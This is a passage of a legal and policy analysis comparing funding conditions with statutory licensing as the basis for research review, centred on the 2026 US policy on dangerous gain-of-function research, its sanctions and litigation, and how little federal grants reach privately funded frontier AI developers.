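# Funding conditions versus statutory authority as the legal basis for research review

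## Research review and the two kinds of legal authority behind it

Research review is an official or institutional check on a project's risks that researchers must pass before or during the work. Governments apply it to experiments on people and animals and to work on dangerous pathogens, and legislators are now debating something similar for the most capable AI models. In the United States, review of dangerous pathogen research rests mostly on federal funding. An agency can make review a condition of its funding, but a laboratory that takes no federal money usually isn't bound by that condition.

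The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The term covers work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven listed ways, such as spreading more easily, infecting new hosts or resisting drugs, and that could cause significant harm to society. The policy aims to end such work worldwide, whoever funds it, but its first footnote concedes that stopping all of it, even at American institutions, requires "additional statutory action". The policy leaves privately funded research to a working group that will explore new regulation and legislation. Without a new statute, officials who judge an experiment too dangerous for anyone to perform can do little more than refuse to fund it.

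### Consent and command

An instrument is the legal means a government uses to make review binding. A grant condition is a duty that a recipient accepts in exchange for public research money. A procurement term is a duty in a contract under which the government buys goods or services. A licensing statute forbids an activity unless an authority permits it, regardless of who funds the activity.

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) draws similar distinctions in the oversight of American laboratories. Some oversight is law with enforceable penalties, and some is federal guidance that becomes mandatory through the terms of a grant or contract. The rest is self-governance, meaning good practice and an institution's internal rules, which can be strict but which no official can enforce.

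A grant condition binds by consent. An agency adopts a policy, which by itself lacks the force of law, and writes its requirements into the terms of its awards. A university agrees to those terms when it accepts the money. If it breaks them, the agency can take the money back or refuse the next application. The terms don't bind a laboratory that never applied. Procurement terms also rest on consent, but through a sale instead of a grant. For biology, U.S. agencies are to put the July 2026 requirements into both research contracts and grants.

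A statute binds people whether or not they have agreed to it. The clearest American example in biology is the regulation of select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a list that Congress ordered two departments to keep. Under the regulations, as the Congressional Research Service quotes them, "an individual or entity shall not possess, use, or transfer" a listed agent without a certificate of registration. The rule covers corporations, partnerships and sole proprietorships as well as universities and government agencies, regardless of who funds them. But it applies only to listed agents and toxins, of which there were 68 in August 2024, so a dangerous experiment on an unlisted organism falls outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) therefore treats the select agent rules as only a partial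 exception to the lack of an overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties.

The two kinds of authority also differ in how easily a government can change them. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy on risky pathogen research that was to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities prepared for it. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it. Two days later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function work, according to the Congressional Research Service. None of this required a new vote in Congress, which is an advantage when a danger is new and legislators are slow. But a later administration can undo a grant condition as quickly as an earlier one imposed it, whereas no president can repeal the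 select agent statutes by executive order.

### P3CO, a review attached to funding

The 2017 Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework shows how review by grant condition works. It followed a 2014 government pause on funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism a new or stronger ability. In January 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the White House science office issued guidance on how departments should review such work. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, then issued its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017). The framework covered proposals likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one that had been made more transmissible or virulent and would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious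 illness or death. It excluded pathogens as found in nature and changes made during surveillance or vaccine production. Once a proposal had passed ordinary scientific review, the funding agency referred it to a departmental group with expertise in fields such as biosafety, law, ethics and public health. The group assessed it against eight criteria, including whether a less risky method could answer the same question equally well, and advised the agency whether to fund it and on what terms. Because the framework was meant to guide HHS's spending, it applied only to research "being considered for funding" and did not cover work for which no one had applied for HHS money.

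HHS reports that the group reviewed four projects. Two, on the transmission of avian influenza, were funded in 2019 after the group recommended changes and the agency made those changes terms of the awards. The other two reached the group in 2019 and 2024. The group found their enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable for HHS funding as proposed, and the NIH institute concerned did not fund it. Four is a small number for a framework adopted in 2017. Few scientists may have proposed such experiments, or the funding agencies, which decided what to refer, may have referred few of them. The two refusals blocked only HHS funding. P3CO gave the department no power over the same experiments if a company or foundation financed them.

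### Who pays for universities and who pays for frontier AI

Grant conditions are more effective when more of the people doing the risky work need the grants. American universities rely heavily on federal money. They spent $117.7 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2024, of which the federal government supplied $64.7 billion, or 55%, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds*. The universities' own funds covered another $30.2 billion, and business supplied $6.4 billion, or about 5%. The center also notes that the largest federal source was HHS, the department that ran P3CO. A university can legally refuse federal terms, but an average one that did so would lose more than half its research budget, so in academic biology a funding condition is almost as binding as a legal requirement.

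University computer science depends even more on federal money. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reports in *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population* that universities spent just under $4 billion on research in computer and information sciences in fiscal 2024, including $2.6 billion from the federal government and $188 million from business. If universities built the most capable AI models, grant conditions would give the government strong control over the field.

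Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, with money from investors and customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in autumn 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the three months to the end of September. The company had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months. Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors in May 2026, and its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $122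 billion in March, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Federal spending on AI research is small beside these sums. The White House requested just over $2.8 billion across all participating agencies for fiscal 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). That total includes AI work inside programmes with another main purpose, such as robotics or data analysis. On the same basis, the agencies spent about $3.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion in fiscal 2025. Anthropic's operating expenses in one quarter were about four times the federal government's estimated annual spending on AI research. The company's long-term commitments are nearly five times the $181.4 billion that the president requested for all federal research and development in fiscal 2026, a figure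 from the Congressional Research Service.

These comparisons are rough. A developer's operating expenses include the cost of serving its customers, and Anthropic's for that quarter also included $2 billion in non-cash charges tied to matching employees' donations. The data centres it has committed to pay for will be used to serve users as well as to train models. But even if only a tenth of Anthropic's expenses that quarter counted as research, it would still be spending about $7 billion a year on research at that rate, well above the federal estimate for 2025.

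The government is not trying to close the gap either. The National Science and Technology Council says federal AI research is meant to complement industry spending. The largest recent addition, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, brings together more than $5 billion for 278 projects, but *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) describes its purpose as using AI to speed up research. Conditions on that money could govern how the funded projects use AI, but would not affect how companies train their own models. Regular budgets are also heading down. The 2026 request for AI research was about a third below the previous year's estimate, although the council notes that actual spending in such priority areas tends to exceed requests. Federal science funding as a whole is due to fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific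 research* (Kovac, 2026). Each cut leaves agencies with fewer projects to attach conditions to.

A developer in this position has little reason to accept a grant condition. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, by Nolan's account, about fifty times the federal request for AI research. If such a developer sells to federal agencies, procurement terms can bind it. Only statutes bind a developer that neither takes grants nor sells to the government.

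### Four questions to ask of any instrument

Knowing whether an instrument rests on consent or command does not settle how well it works. That depends on four further questions.

An instrument's reach is the set of people, institutions and activities it binds. HHS's version of P3CO reached only proposals submitted to HHS and, through the terms of an award, the scientists HHS funded. The select agent rules reach anyone who holds a listed pathogen.

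A review duty also needs a trigger, the fact that brings it into force. Under P3CO, the trigger was a funding agency's judgement that a proposal would probably involve an enhanced pathogen, so review depended heavily on how officials read proposals. Possession triggers the select agent rules, and possession is easier to establish than the likely result of an experiment. A law on AI could apply when a company trains a model or when it releases one. If legislators chose release, a company could train a model and use it internally for months before any duty arose.

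The two kinds of authority also differ in what officials may inspect or stop. The P3CO group read a risk–benefit analysis and a plan for reducing the risks, and it could recommend changes to the experiment or advise against funding it. Under the select agent rules, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, the government investigates the background of the people who will have access, reviews the laboratory's safety, security and incident plans, and examines certain restricted experiments. An applicant who is denied a grant can look for another funder, but it is unlawful to hold the pathogen at all without registration.

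The two kinds of authority also carry different penalties. A grantee that breaks the terms of its funding can lose that funding and its eligibility for future grants. Under the select agent rules, the HHS inspector general can impose civil fines on any person or institution, funded or not. Losing funding may well be the heavier penalty for a university laboratory that depends on federal grants. It would be no penalty for a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue and no federal grants, and a fine would have to be far larger than one designed for laboratories to affect that company's decisions.

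## How a grant condition makes review binding

The July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research ties duties to federal money from before a scientist submits a proposal until the funded work ends.

### One proposal's route through the 2026 policy

Suppose a university virologist wants NIH to fund a study of which mutations would let an animal virus infect human airway cells. Changing which hosts an agent can infect is one of the seven outcomes the policy lists. Before the university submits the proposal, the virologist must decide whether the work falls under the policy and attest to that decision in writing.

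The U.S. government policy sorts proposals by how likely a listed outcome is. Research that seeks or achieves such an outcome, or runs a "substantial risk" of achieving it, counts as DGOF research if it could also do significant harm to society, and no agency may fund it. Research that could lead to such an outcome is "potential DGOF research", which an agency may fund after a special review. An outcome counts as potential if scientists with the relevant expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if it is technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy doesn't quantify either phrase, so the virologist must judge whether the risk is substantial, which rules out funding, or merely non-trivial, which leads to review. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice,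 according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu).

If the study may qualify, the virologist takes it to the university's institutional review entity. This committee has at least five members, who must know enough biology to assess such work and have no conflict of interest. The virologist and the committee write an initial risk–benefit analysis before the proposal goes to NIH. Another university official, the designated contact for DGOF research, certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.

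NIH staff then check the attestation and look for undeclared risky work. If NIH is considering the proposal for funding, it asks for a full risk–benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place, not just add locked laboratories and better cybersecurity. The virologist might, for instance, test the mutations in virus particles that cannot reproduce.

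The assessment and plan go to the Independent Third-Party Review Body, a single panel that serves every federal funding agency. Its officials and specialists are to cover fields from microbiology and biosafety to law enforcement and ethics. The panel should finish within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 if the research responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. It makes a recommendation, and NIH decides whether to fund the research.

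Unlike the P3CO group, which depended on referrals from the funding agencies, the new panel may itself audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, in which investigators declare that the policy does not apply. This is an improvement in principle, although auditors will catch only what they can detect from the proposal.

If NIH funds the study, the mitigation plan becomes part of the award terms, and the university's committee must check at least once a year that the virologist is following it. If the risk rises during the work, the virologist must halt and notify the committee, the university's contact and NIH, which may require a new plan or another review. If the work may have become DGOF research, the virologist must stop at once and notify all three within 24 hours. This duty also covers funded projects that never went to the panel. An investigator can lose funding for failing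 to recognise unexpected DGOF research as well as for concealing it. The ban doesn't cover purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern.

### Missed dates and paused projects

Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish the review panel, and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to universities. Elsewhere the policy gives departments 180 days for their guidance, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, uses the 120-day limit. As of early December, NIH does not appear to have published the guidance and no agency appears to have announced the panel, although officials could have convened it without publicity. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to form their own committees, and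 if the guidance is not published by then, they will have to do so without knowing what standards the committees should apply.

The delay affects work that NIH stopped last year. In its May 2025 notice, *Implementation Update*, NIH told everyone holding an award to search their own projects for possible DGOF research. Under a second notice in June, as quoted on the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* page, NIH would terminate support for such work by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend it everywhere else. NIH's July 2026 notice says the suspension will end once both the guidance and the review mechanisms exist. In early September the agency's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused.

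Huxiu reports 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Scientists it quotes object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the paused work involves antibodies rather than direct work with a pathogen. The president's order had called for a new policy within 120 days, by early September 2025, but the policy came more than ten months late. So far, the grant condition has halted the affected scientists' work without the review that was supposed to follow.

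### Where the authority comes from

The policy carries out Executive Order 14292 of 5 May 2025, published as the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It tells agencies to write four terms into every life-science grant and research contract:

- The recipient agrees that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, a word with a specific meaning in fraud law.
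- The recipient certifies that it does not take part in certain dangerous research abroad.
- The agency may treat a violation by one grant recipient as a violation by that person's employer.
- A violator may lose current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

The order cites 42 U.S.C. 6627, which Congress passed as part of a spending act in December 2022, as its authority to replace the earlier policy. The statute requires the White House science office to review and update federal policy on proposals for federal funding that involve pathogens of pandemic potential. It also restricts funding for some research in countries of concern. The 2026 policy is broader and covers any biological agent that could cause significant harm, including one that threatens only crops. To cover that wider range, agencies have to rely mainly on their general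 power to set the terms of their awards.

That power is limited because award terms rank low in the law of grants. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) explains that the statute creating a grant programme comes first, followed by federal regulations, then agency guidance and the terms of the individual award. An agency may design a programme only within the bounds Congress set, so a grant condition needs a basis in statute even though the recipient has agreed to it.

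Recent lawsuits over diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes show what can happen when that root is weak. The administration required grant recipients to certify that they ran no DEI programmes that broke discrimination law, and it used almost the same materiality clause as the pathogen order. CRS's *False Claims Act Enforcement Involving Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Programs* (2026) describes three lines of attack:

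- More than 30 cities and counties argued that the housing and transport departments had no statutory authority for their conditions. A district court provisionally blocked the conditions because they concerned controversial policy matters "unrelated to the authorizing statute".
- In another case, a court provisionally blocked DEI conditions at three departments, including HHS, for being too vague to tell recipients what they could safely do.
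- Chicago and Saint Paul challenged a condition on police grants. In January 2026 a court held that it probably violated the Constitution's Spending Clause, under which conditions must relate to the purpose of the funding.

The government had appealed the first two rulings by March 2026, so the law was not settled. For pathogen research, vagueness is a more promising objection than claims that a condition is unrelated to the grant or lacks authority from Congress. A biosafety term on a virology grant plainly relates to what the grant pays for, and Congress has told the executive to make policy on at least part of the subject. But a university must certify its judgement about "non-trivial" likelihoods and "significant negative societal consequences", and faces severe penalties if officials later disagree. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told Huxiu's source that the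 policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research.

NIH has long imposed safety rules through grant conditions. Its existing biosafety rules for work with engineered genetic material bind institutions as "a term and condition of award", according to an NIH comparison (2026). In August, NIH proposed extending these rules to research on naturally occurring human pathogens, toxins and most genetically modified organisms. It also proposed requiring each institution to give a written assurance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time.

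### Sanctions, from suspension to fraud

The mildest sanction an agency can impose is to withhold or suspend funds while it investigates, or to terminate the award. Under the 2026 policy, it may also bar the violator from federal life-science funding for up to five years. The agency may attribute an investigator's violation to the employer. One virologist's false attestation could therefore put a whole university's biomedical funding at risk, which gives administrators a strong reason to check what their scientists sign.

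Debarment is broader and formally excludes an organisation from grants and contracts across the federal government for a set period. Federal rules say this period should generally not exceed three years unless the circumstances warrant more. The legal test is whether the organisation is "presently responsible", meaning fit to do business with the government. In *Be Careful What Certifications You Sign (Even Those You Don’t Sign)*, Locaria and Siegel (2026) write that a finding that an organisation is not presently responsible is often "tantamount to a corporate death penalty". They add that a fraud case almost automatically leads officials to consider debarment. A knowingly false statement can also bring criminal charges.

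The largest financial penalties come from the False Claims Act, which prohibits knowingly making false claims for federal money. A violator owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, currently between $14,308 and $28,619. The government can sue, or a private whistleblower can sue on its behalf and keep part of the proceeds. A laboratory member who knows that an attestation was false therefore has a financial reason to report it.

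According to CRS, the plaintiff must prove that there was a claim for payment, that it was false, that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility, and that the falsehood was material, meaning capable of influencing the government's decision to pay. The knowledge requirement protects an honest investigator who misjudges an experiment, but it gives less protection to a careless institution. Locaria and Siegel note that courts have treated a failure to maintain adequate internal controls as reckless disregard, and can attribute junior employees' knowledge to the organisation. A university whose review committee approves every attestation without reading it would therefore have a weak defence.

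### Why the terms call compliance "material"

The leading case on materiality is *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), which concerned a mental health clinic that billed a public insurance programme for treatment by unqualified staff. The Supreme Court held that a claim for payment can be false because of what it leaves out. It may be a misleading half-truth if the recipient makes specific statements about its work while hiding a breach of an important requirement. But the Court also called materiality a demanding test that minor breaches do not meet.

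Under *Escobar*, a label in the contract helps the government but does not by itself prove that a rule is material. Judges also look at how the government responds to violations. If the recipient knows that an agency consistently refuses to pay when someone breaks a particular rule, that suggests the rule is material. If the agency pays in full despite knowing about a breach, that is strong evidence that the rule is not material.

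The materiality term in the 2026 policy helps the government establish the first of these points. In the virologist's case, prosecutors could also point to the funding ban, since NIH could not lawfully have paid for DGOF research, and to the projects that NIH suspended in 2025. Materiality would be harder to prove for a late training record. The executive order calls compliance "in all respects" material, but a court applying *Escobar* would be unlikely to accept that every paperwork failure could have changed the decision to pay. How NIH responds to violations over the next few years will matter more than the wording, because each time it keeps funding a project despite a known violation, it will weaken later cases.

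Suppose the virologist knew the study was DGOF research, the university knowingly or recklessly certified the opposite, and NIH paid eight claims of $250,000 each, for a total of $2 million. If a court counts the whole grant as the government's loss, the university owes $6 million in trebled damages. The penalties for the eight claims add between $114,464 and $228,952, bringing the total to about $6.1 million to $6.2 million.

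Courts do not always calculate the loss that way. In *United States ex rel. Feldman v. van Gorp* (2012), a case about an NIH grant for training researchers, a federal appeals court allowed the government to recover everything it had paid after the false statements, because it had not received the training programme it had agreed to fund. In a 2010 case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, another appeals court said a jury should consider the value of the services the government had received. A university might therefore argue that its experiments produced useful data, and if it persuaded the court that the work was worth half the price, the trebled damages would fall to $3 million. Timing also matters, because if the research became dangerous only after the fifth payment and the university then concealed the danger, only the last three claims would be false.

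| How the court counts the loss | Loss | Trebled | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant, eight false claims | $2,000,000 | $6,000,000 | $114,464–$228,952 | $6,114,464–$6,228,952 |
| Work worth half the price, eight false claims | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $114,464–$228,952 | $3,114,464–$3,228,952 |
| Only the last three claims false | $750,000 | $2,250,000 | $42,924–$85,857 | $2,292,924–$2,335,857 |

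In every version, an institution's liability under the act is roughly proportional to the federal money it took under false pretences. A small grant would therefore lead to a small fraud case even if the experiment were very dangerous.

### Enforcement on record

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses, received the best-known sanction for breaking safety terms. Its grant required it to stop and notify NIH if an engineered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original strain, an early version of the halt-and-report duty in the 2026 policy. NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had not promptly reported such a result. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in its April 2018 progress report. HHS suspended the organisation from federal funding in May 2024, citing its reporting and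 its poor oversight of the Wuhan laboratory, and debarred it for five years in January 2025. This was a severe sanction for an organisation that depended on public grants, but the debarment came nearly seven years after the disputed report, too late to prevent any harm from the experiment.

In March 2019 the Justice Department announced that Duke University would pay $112.5 million to settle allegations that it had used fabricated data in applications and reports for grants from NIH and the Environmental Protection Agency. Joseph Thomas, a former Duke employee who had brought the case as a whistleblower, received $33.75 million. A false safety attestation could plausibly lead to a large recovery too, but the Duke case is not a precedent for one, because no court found Duke liable and the allegations concerned research results, not biological risk.

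The four P3CO reviews add little to this record because they all took place before the work was funded. A grant condition is easiest to use at that stage, since an agency can decline to fund an experiment without proving a breach or anyone's state of mind.

### How a recipient can fight a termination

Agencies end grants for two reasons, according to CRS's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration’s Grant Terminations* (2026). They may say that the recipient broke the terms, which is termination for cause, or that the project no longer fits the administration's priorities. The second reason has been more common since January 2025. Congress has restricted some terminations by statute. For example, an agency must follow a prescribed process to cut off funds for race or sex discrimination, and CRS notes that individual grant programmes can have their own termination rules.

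A recipient who wants to sue now has to divide the case between two courts. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), researchers persuaded a district court to cancel both NIH's new funding guidance and the grant terminations based on it. The Supreme Court suspended the part of the order that restored the grants. According to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Stays District Court Order Vacating NIH Grant Terminations*, the Court reasoned that a challenge to a termination is in substance a claim for money, which belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court for such suits against the government. The Court also thought that NIH might never recover money paid out during the case.

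Justice Barrett's vote decided the outcome. Four justices would have left the whole case with the district court, and four would have removed all of it. Barrett sent the challenge to the terminations to the Court of Federal Claims and left the challenge to the guidance with the district court. The National Law Review points out that none of the other eight justices supported this split. Lower courts soon began to follow it. The law firm Feldesman's *U.S. Supreme Court Allows Hundreds of NIH Grant Terminations to Stand* calls the result a "two-track" route.

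A virologist who loses an NIH grant must ask a district court to strike down the agency's pathogen guidance as arbitrary and ask the Court of Federal Claims for the lost money. The Court of Federal Claims can award damages but generally cannot order NIH to reinstate a grant. Even a researcher who wins both cases may have lost staff and samples by then. An agency can therefore usually stop an experiment that depends on its money and defend the decision later.

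A proposed rule would further strengthen the agencies' position. On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending rules for the president, and 41 other agencies proposed changes to the general regulations on grants. The current text lets an agency end an award, where the law permits, if the award no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities". According to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, the new text would allow termination whenever it is "in the interest of" the agency, judged by its priorities at the time. *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, reports that the proposal would also give agencies a new power to suspend awards for up to 90 days and would remove the right to appeal discretionary terminations within the agency. An agency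 could then end a pathogen project without accusing anyone of breaking the 2026 policy, and the researcher would have to go straight to court to challenge the decision.

The California Attorney General's *OMB Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance Comment Letter* (2026) argues that the proposed rule would impose sweeping conditions across the government without authority from Congress. A stopgap spending act signed on 2 September freezes the proposal until 11 December 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). In mid-November, legislators had still not decided whether to extend the freeze, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026). In *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), the American Institute of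 Biological Sciences was urging scientists to write to legislators.

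## How far grant conditions reach beyond the funded project

An agency that funds an experiment can usually stop it, but an ordinary grant condition does not cover other experiments that the same laboratory runs with money from a company or foundation. The government has tried to extend grant conditions to those experiments. It can make a recipient responsible for everything done at the institution, or control what the recipient buys. It can also warn laboratories without federal funding that their current conduct may count against them if they ever apply for it.

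### A virus built with the university's own money

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a preprint about a hybrid coronavirus. They wanted to know why the Omicron variant caused milder disease than the strain of early 2020, so they put Omicron's spike protein, the part that attaches to human cells, onto the older virus. In mice bred to be susceptible, the older strain killed 100%, the hybrid 80% and Omicron none. Critics saw a virus that combined Omicron's ability to evade immunity with much of the older strain's lethality. The university replied that the hybrid was less deadly than the virus the team had started from.

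Officials at NIH's infectious disease institute said the team had not cleared the experiment with them. The university replied that clearance was unnecessary because it had paid for the experiment itself. The preprint acknowledged NIH grants, but the university said these had only helped develop tools that the team used. NIH said it would look into whether its grant rules applied. HHS's P3CO framework raised the same problem, because it covered only proposals for HHS funding. The dispute over whether the experiment should have had a federal review therefore became one about which funds had supported it.

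The university's biosafety committee had approved the experiment, as had the Boston Public Health Commission, which regulates such laboratories under city rules. The biosafety committee's role came from an older and wider grant condition. NIH's rules on engineered genetic material cover all such work at the institutions it supports, including experiments that someone else pays for. But a biosafety committee mainly asks whether a laboratory can contain an organism, while P3CO reviewers also asked whether the likely benefits justified making it.

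### What a funded institution owes for its private work

The July 2026 policy also applies to the whole institution. Any institution that receives federal money for life sciences must check all its proposed and current life-science research against the policy's definitions. It must have a way of finding privately funded DGOF and potential DGOF research, and must report annually on what it finds to its main federal funder in the field. Key staff on funded projects must disclose non-federal support, including donated materials, which gives officials another way to notice private work.

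The U.S. government policy counts companies as research institutions, so a biotechnology firm with one federal life-science grant takes on the policy's duties for all its research. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026) ranks this institution-wide reach among the policy's most consequential features. For private work, though, the policy recommends most of the review steps but does not require them.

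| Step | Federally funded project | Private project at a funded institution | Institution with no federal life-science money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the work with the definitions | Required | Required | Encouraged |
| Assess risks and benefits of potential DGOF research | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Submit potential DGOF research to the independent panel | Required | Not required | Not required |
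| Report to an agency | Before funding, and when risks change | Once a year | Not required |
| Avoid DGOF research | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |

If this policy had been in force in 2022, Boston University would have had to tell NIH about the hybrid virus, provided it judged the work to be at least potential DGOF research. The report could have arrived months after the experiment ended, and no federal panel would have assessed the plan beforehand. Officials would at least learn from annual reports how much of this work is privately funded, which nobody now knows. The public may not find out, because the policy tells agencies to treat institutions' reports as proprietary business information where appropriate, even though Executive Order 14292 called for a public source of information on dangerous research that would include privately funded work as far as the law allowed.

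One term in the order could reach further. It requires agencies to make recipients certify that they do not "operate, participate in, or fund" any DGOF research "or other life-science research in foreign countries" that poses serious risks and breaks the order's rules. If "in foreign countries" applies only to the "other life-science research", the certification would also cover DGOF research on a university's own campus, whoever paid for it. The narrower reading, which limits the whole term to work abroad, fits the order's focus on foreign laboratories. The July policy omits this certification from its list of award terms, so agencies will have to decide whether to use it and what it means.

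The policy is also unclear about which institutions its duties apply to. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that one passage requires a review committee only where funded work has DGOF potential, while another requires one at every institution with federal life-science funding. Baer asks how the duties apply to affiliated hospitals, joint ventures and separately incorporated research foundations. If a separate legal identity exempts an affiliate, a university could move its privately funded virology there and not have to report it.

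### What the Supreme Court allows

Three Supreme Court cases, none of them about science, mark out how far the government can stretch a condition.

Grove City College, a private institution in Pennsylvania, took no direct federal aid, but some of its students paid their fees with federal grants. The Education Department asked the college to certify that it complied with Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in federally assisted education. The college refused, although nobody had accused it of discriminating, and the department moved to cut off the students' grants. In *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the grants counted as aid to the college and that the department could demand the certificate. But Title IX covered any "program or activity" that received aid, which the Court took to mean the college's financial aid programme, not the college as a whole.

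Congress reversed that narrow reading in the Civil Rights Restoration Act of 1987, which it passed over President Reagan's veto in March 1988. For Title IX and three other civil rights laws, the act defines a programme as "all of the operations" of a university if any part of it receives federal aid. The act covers a whole company only if the aid goes to the company as a whole, or if the company's main business is in a listed field such as education or health care. Otherwise it covers only the plant or separate facility that receives the aid. Congress can therefore attach a condition to an entire institution, but it had to do so explicitly, and it has passed no equivalent definition for laboratory safety.

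*Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (*FAIR*, 2006) concerned the Solomon Amendment, which withheld many kinds of federal funding from a whole university if any part of it gave military recruiters worse access to students than other employers. The military then excluded openly gay people, and a group of law schools argued that the condition forced them to endorse that policy. The Court ruled unanimously against them. The statute governed what the schools did and left them free to criticise the military. Congress could have used its power to raise armies to order universities to admit recruiters, so it could also make access a condition of funding.

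In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that Congress may specify which activities it wants to subsidise, but may not use the subsidy to regulate speech "outside the contours of the program itself". A 2003 law required groups that took federal money to fight HIV abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups feared that this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help and force them to censor privately funded discussions. The Court struck down the requirement as applied to them by six votes to two. The government had argued that a group could speak freely through an affiliate. The Court answered that a clearly separate affiliate would not let the group express its own beliefs, and a closely linked one would make the group look hypocritical. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought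 the government could reasonably choose partners that shared its aims.

Based on these decisions, a court would ask whether Congress authorised a condition as broad as an institution-wide research duty, whether Congress could have ordered the same conduct directly, and, if the condition restricts speech, whether it stays within the work the government is paying for.

If an agency required universities to review privately funded virus experiments as well as report them, the government would begin its defense with *FAIR*. Making a virus is conduct, and Congress already regulates everyone who holds a listed pathogen, so it could presumably order every laboratory to review dangerous experiments. Under *FAIR*, it could then also require that review as a condition of a grant. The requirement is relevant to the funded work too, because public and private projects often share staff, freezers and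 containment rooms, and an infection in one can close the other. An agency has good reason not to fund virology at a university that doesn't know what other experiments its virologists are running.

The university's better reply is that the executive, not Congress, would be imposing the duty. In *FAIR*, the Court compared a condition that Congress had written with a law that Congress could have passed. The executive has no general power to order private laboratories to review their experiments. The 2022 statute behind the policy deals with proposals for federal funding, and Congress added nothing like the "all of the operations" language of 1987. NIH can point to its decades of institution-wide biosafety rules, but long practice is weaker support than a statute.

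A public university might also call the threatened loss of funding coercive. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012) the Court held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money to make them expand the programme. Research grants are a far smaller share of any state's budget than Medicaid, so this argument looks weak, even though refusing the conditions might be ruinous for a university.

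Free speech matters more if officials try to control what private projects publish. The July policy instructs research institutions to "avoid public release of information compromising national security". This instruction appears in a paragraph that begins with privately funded research, and nothing limits it to federally funded results. If NIH cut a university's grants because it had published privately funded findings, the dispute would resemble the HIV case far more than the one about recruiters. A duty to identify and report private experiments would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but a duty to keep their results quiet would be much harder to defend.

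### Rules on what recipients buy

Biologists who need a gene often order it from a company that makes the DNA to their design. The supplier can check customers and compare orders with the genomes of dangerous organisms, which can make it harder for someone to assemble a pathogen from parts. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces these checks to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private organisations began developing screening for companies to use voluntarily.

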